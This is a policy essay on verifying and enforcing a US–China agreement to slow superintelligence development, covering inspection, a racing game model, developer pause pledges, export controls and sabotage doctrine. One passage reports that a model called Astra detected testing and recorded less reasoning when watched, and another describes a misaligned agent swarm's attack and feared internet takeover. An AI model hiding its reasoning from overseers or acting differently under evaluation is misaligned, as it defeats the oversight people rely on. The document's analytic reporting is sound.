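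Checking and secrecy have long been in conflict in arms control. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that AI has a worse form of the same problem, because better monitoring shows inspectors more of what a country would prefer to hide.

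Gargiulo and Kulp note, for example, that attackers have used physical signals similar to those the power sensors record to recover a model's design and even its weights, the numbers that make it work. A company would reasonably want to know who had built the sensors and who kept the recordings, as would a government whose armed forces used the data centre.

Hashes let inspectors confirm a record without reading it, but at some point somebody has to examine the original data. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a separate data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and admit that this is "a tall order". Baker and colleagues would check only operations that use thousands of chips for months, so that ordinary companies and universities could keep their privacy. That limit is sensible today, but it becomes less safe each year as the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls.

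A less ambitious agreement would need less access. Under one such agreement, discussed in War on the Rocks, the United States and China would announce large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but would not limit their size. Even that may be some way off. In September the two governments discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was still not working by mid-November, according to VOA.

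The negotiators of the 1963 nuclear test ban never agreed on the number of inspections. The treaty they signed banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. Negotiators on AI may be tempted to leave out military data centres, or the models that companies use only for their own research.

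## Why states and developers may refuse or break an agreement

Inspectors can help two governments that both want to hold back on developing superintelligence. Whether a government wants to hold back depends partly on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is and partly on what it expects its rival to do.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states must each choose whether to race to build superintelligence or hold back. The scores in this example are invented, and higher is better. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, because both spend heavily and neither gains an advantage. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

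Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both race and get 1, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose that any race, even by one state, carries a probability p of a catastrophe in which both states get −6 instead. A state that races alone can expect

4(1 − p) − 6p = 4 − 10p,

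which is more than 3 only if p is below 10%. Above that, each state would rather hold back, provided the other does too.

If the rival is already racing, however, a state's expected result is 1 − 7p if it joins in and −6p if it holds back. Joining in is better by 1 − p, so racing is still the best reply unless catastrophe is certain. A state that holds back runs the same risk of catastrophe and also loses the race. The table gives one state's expected result with no risk and with a 20% risk.

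| What happens | No risk | 20% risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | −1.2 |
| Both race | 1 | −0.4 |

At a 20% risk neither state has a reason to cheat on a rival that is holding back, but each still has a reason to fear being cheated. Holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will also hold back is at least

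(1 − p) ÷ 9p.

That is about 44% when p is 20%, but 81% when p is 12%. The states must also agree about the danger. If one puts p at only 5%, it expects a payoff of 3.5 from racing alone and will race. The other should then race too, even if it believes the risk is 20%.

Inspection can provide some of the missing confidence. Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability d, early enough for the rival to catch up, and both sides then race on equal terms. Even with no risk of catastrophe, the expected payoff from cheating is then 4 − 3d, which is less than the 3 from complying if d is above one in three. Inspectors could therefore miss much of the cheating and still leave cheats worse off on average, provided they catch the rest in time.

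All these thresholds depend on the invented numbers. If racing alone were worth 20 instead of 4, it would be worthwhile up to a risk of about 65%. If the catastrophe were worth −96 instead of −6, racing would stop being worthwhile at a risk of 1%. Much of the argument in Parliament is about these two numbers. Lord Markham thought the first to build superintelligence would probably win everything, which would make the prize enormous. Sobel thinks nobody could control it, in which case there would be no prize.

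The game is also based on the assumption that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. But two hurried projects can go wrong in more ways than a single project can. If a second racer does add to the danger, a state might sensibly hold back even if its rival races. With a 20% risk from one racer, the state should hold back if joining in would raise the risk above about 31%.

### The American position

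President Trump talks as if superintelligence has large benefits and little risk. In September he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch.

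Trump's position is harder to interpret because he and his officials use "superintelligence", or SI, to mean artificial intelligence in general, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains. When he promises to encourage superintelligence, he may mean only that he likes AI. He has plainly rejected global rules, but that does not necessarily rule out a bargain with China about systems that nobody could control.

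At home, Trump has accepted self-regulation. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and the President's displeasure, though a different president might not object.

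The Accord could still be useful to Burnham. His third principle is that outside experts should check how developers manage risk, and the leading American companies have now agreed to something similar at their president's invitation. British diplomats could present that part of the Manchester Compact as an American idea, which would be easier to promote in Washington than anything that sounds like global regulation.

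A treaty would be much harder. The president negotiates treaties, and two-thirds of the senators voting must approve them. Even after the Democrats take control of the Senate in January, supporters would need Republican votes.

### The Chinese position

China's official statements favour both cooperation and human control. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) called for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that stop other countries from developing AI, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI and ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which Rediff quoted. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported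 both leaders' remarks, and Xi's are clearly closer to Burnham's.

Xi's words committed China to very little, though. A government can endorse human control and go on training larger models, as every government with a frontier developer now does. China also has an interest in slowing the United States, which leads in AI, and Beijing suspects Washington of wanting to slow China. Beijing has voiced concern that American AI executives' calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026).

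The suspicion is reasonable, because some of the same executives want tighter limits on China's supply of chips. A halt today would also leave the United States ahead. China would probably want something in return for accepting that, most obviously access to chips.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September. A Xinhua report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

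The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Reuters reported that China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is small, but a treaty that bans superintelligence needs both sides to mean the same thing by the word.

In a speech in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that, besides the warning channel, he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

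The Shenzhen meeting produced one new understanding. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA reported that none of the written statements after the talks included this understanding. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

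"Involved" could mean very little, since it covers even an officer who approves a strike in three seconds because the software suggested it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The warning channel was still not working in mid-November. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami this December. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they might prefer to start with farm trade, where results are easier and could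 build trust.

After three months, the dialogue has produced an unwritten understanding about weapons and a promise of a hotline. Neither would slow the development of AI, but the hotline would be worth having. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government, and an early call could prevent retaliation. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the partial test ban.

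### What developers have promised

AI companies face the same problem as states. None wants to slow down first, because its rivals can win its customers, investors and researchers while it holds back (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*).

On 28 July leading figures from all the major developers signed a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026). Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, as interpreting "pace" to mean avoiding a drastic acceleration rather than putting the brakes on development. He thought most of the signatories wanted better chatbots and better medicine, but not a superintelligence in 2027.

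Dario Amodei took up the phrase in September. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm of agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

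His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two need rivals or governments to join.

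The table separates promises of these two kinds.

| Who and when | Promise | Does it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Safeguards for high-risk models | Yes. It may relax them if a competitor releases a high-risk model without them |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2026 | To advocate a pause | Yes. Other companies and countries must do the same |
| Anthropic, June | To support a way of slowing or pausing AI worldwide | Yes. The leading developers must take part and prove that they have slowed |
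| Anthropic, September | To admit embedded evaluators | No |
| OpenAI, September | A pause in training and evaluating its most capable models | No |
| Anthropic, November | To delay its next model by six weeks or more, and wait 14 days before using a new one for capability research | No |
| OpenAI, November | Limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become | Mostly. It proposes them as a standard for the whole industry |

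A company that expects its rivals to refuse can easily make a conditional promise, because it does not expect to have to keep it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa took this view of Anthropic's June proposal. "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down," he said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

But a sincere company would also make a conditional promise if it believed that slowing down alone was pointless. Outsiders cannot tell whether the promise is sincere until somebody offers to organise a joint pause, which governments could do. Treaties often take effect only once certain states have joined. This protects each of those states from being the only one to hold back, but it also lets any one of them block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states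 ratify it, and 30 years later it is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have signed but not ratified it.

Companies may also need a government's permission to cooperate. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

### How much the companies have slowed down

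The unilateral pauses of 2026 were short. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said this probably lost it much of a several-month lead. In the summer OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking.

According to Rodriguez, Astra then detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when it detected that somebody was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not establish whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. The pause served only part of its purpose because it ended before OpenAI had the answer it had paused to find.

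OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, gives the company's view. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI makes major safety decisions, such as its costly pause in September, without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The company therefore lacks the same assurance that is missing in the two-state game.

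OpenAI suggests shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI will publish its own progress on this measure, so its competitors will be able to see it. Negotiators could use a number like this, but they could not tell from a low perplexity what a model will do when someone gives it tools and a goal.

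Anthropic announced its six-week delay on the same day but is continuing smaller experiments. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Tech Trenches, a blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date or will see the new one. Anthropic had also told prospective investors in October that it was delaying the training of a new model by more than a month, but it released Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. The blog's objection about evidence is fair, but the delay is probably genuine, because misleading investors in a prospectus would carry a serious legal risk.

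Embedded evaluators are the obvious way to check such claims. thezvi thinks they have not yet received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets. Payment is another concern, since The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. It also argues that Amodei's rules would create a cartel, because only large companies could afford to comply. To answer both complaints, governments could pay the evaluators themselves and exempt developers whose models are well behind the frontier.

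The size of the American lead limits what a delay by American companies can achieve. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-week delay by all the American companies would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but a delay that long would use up the whole lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

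China might slow down somewhat if American developers did, even without agreeing to. thezvi thinks the American lead over China is larger than it looks, because following the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. A developer that learns from American models would have less to learn from if those models stopped improving, though nobody knows how large this effect would be.

Amodei still opposes a full pause. thezvi would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who mattered. This is a good question to put to every developer, because the answer would show whether the obstacle is a lack of assurance that its rivals would stop, or whether the company wants to continue even if they do.

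### Chips as a penalty

An agreement also has to deal with states that refuse to join. The penalty proposals mention most often is cutting off their supply of AI chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic credits export controls with helping democracies keep a substantial lead in computing power. Amodei has proposed a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and deny them to adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

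The United States tightened its controls on chip exports again three days before Trump met Xi. Despite the earlier controls, Chinese companies could still use American chips remotely in data centres outside China, so exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

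The controls are also inconsistent. The US licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and Trump has suggested that the more advanced Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years. Bessent has complained that the Commerce Department is too slow to restrict certain others. China can also retaliate because it supplies minerals that chipmakers need, such as gallium and germanium, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in November.

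A more basic problem with using the present export controls to enforce an agreement is that China faces them whether or not it races, so they give it no reason to stop. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would then have to slow down and still go without the chips. MIRI's draft treaty would instead let a country that joins keep its chips and use them under supervision. If the United States wants the controls to support an agreement, it will have to say what China could do to have them relaxed.

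### Sanctions

Broader economic sanctions have a mixed record. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in about a third of the cases they studied. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape examined 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought that in most of the others, force had decided the result or the target had never really given in.

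Sanctions have a mixed record in the two most relevant cases. They helped bring Iran to the 2015 agreement, which limited its uranium enrichment, although the United States left the agreement three years later. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite some of the heaviest sanctions in the world.

Sanctions would probably work best if the United States and China applied them together to a smaller country. They would be a poor way to make either of those two join, since each can seriously harm the other's economy. Britain has limited influence, so it could add some pressure to a joint effort but could not lead one.

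### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a deterrent that needs no agreement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project.

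The rivals would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as having an insider spoil a training run. If that failed, they could attack the data centre or its power supply with malware or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Because every state would know this, none would have much to gain by racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this situation already exists, since large data centres are hard to defend. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would respond, building data centres far from cities, and allowing some inspection.

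In the two-state game, a credible threat of sabotage, like inspection, makes a state that races alone less likely to get its payoff of 4. The threat works without either state trusting the other, and it would also apply to states that had signed no agreement.

However, the threat has to be clear to deter anyone. David Abecassis, who later helped to write MIRI's draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the line a state must not cross was too vague, and that a rival that waited until AI was rapidly improving itself might act too late. Several companies are gradually automating more of their research, and no government has said at what point it would respond.

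Sabotage may also fail, because a developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere and rebuild. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, found that Iraq responded to Israel's 1981 bombing of its Osirak reactor with a larger, secret programme. A successful attack could be worse, because the country attacked might retaliate without considering whether the attacker had meant to prevent a catastrophe. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), from the American research institute RAND, warned that the doctrine could make the competition less stable.

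An agreement would remove some of these problems. MIRI's draft also allows attacks on data centres, but only after the agreement's members have set numerical limits and inspectors have looked for violations. A state would at least know what would provoke an attack. The threat would still do little to deter a small, undetected project running on ordinary computers.

Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has become more worried about the technology itself. On 22 November he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people, according to VOA. The sabotage doctrine is meant to stop one state from dominating the others, so it would do nothing if all of them advanced at the same pace towards a system that none could control.

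### The case that agreement is unattainable

The United States and China are competing for advanced AI, which might give one of them a lasting military advantage. Their armed forces and intelligence services already want it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites June press reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Neither government will readily let the other's inspectors examine what such models are doing, and nobody has a proven way to detect forbidden research without that access.

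The gap between the two countries is also small. When a rival is only months behind, a state that stops in good faith could lose its lead before inspectors confirmed that anyone was cheating. The American president, whose consent is essential, says he opposes any global rules.

Arms control has broken down before, even between much better-matched partners. In June Anthropic pointed to the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under close inspection. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after years of accusing Russia of breaking it. American officials also complained that the treaty had never bound China.

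The argument for refusing or breaking an agreement depends on three beliefs: that whoever builds superintelligence first could control it, that cheating would go undetected for long enough to matter, and that leaders will continue to think the danger is small. The second is the best supported. There is hardly any evidence that the first developer could control superintelligence, since AISI's directors found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

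### The case that it is attainable

If nobody could control a superintelligence, a state that built one would gain nothing from it, so the United States and China would have the same interest in stopping, however much they disliked each other. Xi says that AI must stay under human control, and Bessent wants to keep "human judgment firmly in command", as Sputnik quoted him. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. None of them has agreed to stop, but they all accept that humans should stay in control, and an agreement would start from that premise.

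An agreement would need few participants at first, because a handful of companies in two countries train most of the leading models, on chips from even fewer suppliers. According to Rodriguez, two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so a president who slowed it down would not necessarily lose votes.

Governments can also change their minds quickly. The Soviet Union walked out of talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in November 1983, and four years later Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. He and Ronald Reagan did not need to trust each other, because inspectors would watch the missiles being destroyed. The treaty lasted more than 30 years, which would be a very long time given the pace of AI development.

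This case depends on leaders in both capitals coming to believe that the danger is serious and learning that the other side does too. It also depends on effective inspection. Inspecting large training runs is fairly realistic, because governments could count the chips. The methods for inspecting AI research done by existing models are not ready, and developers rely on that kind of research more every month.

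The pessimists are probably right about a full prohibition while Trump is in office, until January 2029. Their case is weaker after that because it depends so much on the opinions of a few leaders. Washington and Beijing could reach a limited agreement sooner. Each could notify the other of its largest training runs and let inspectors confirm how many chips it has. Neither would lose its position in AI development by doing so, and both would gain some practice in verifying an agreement.
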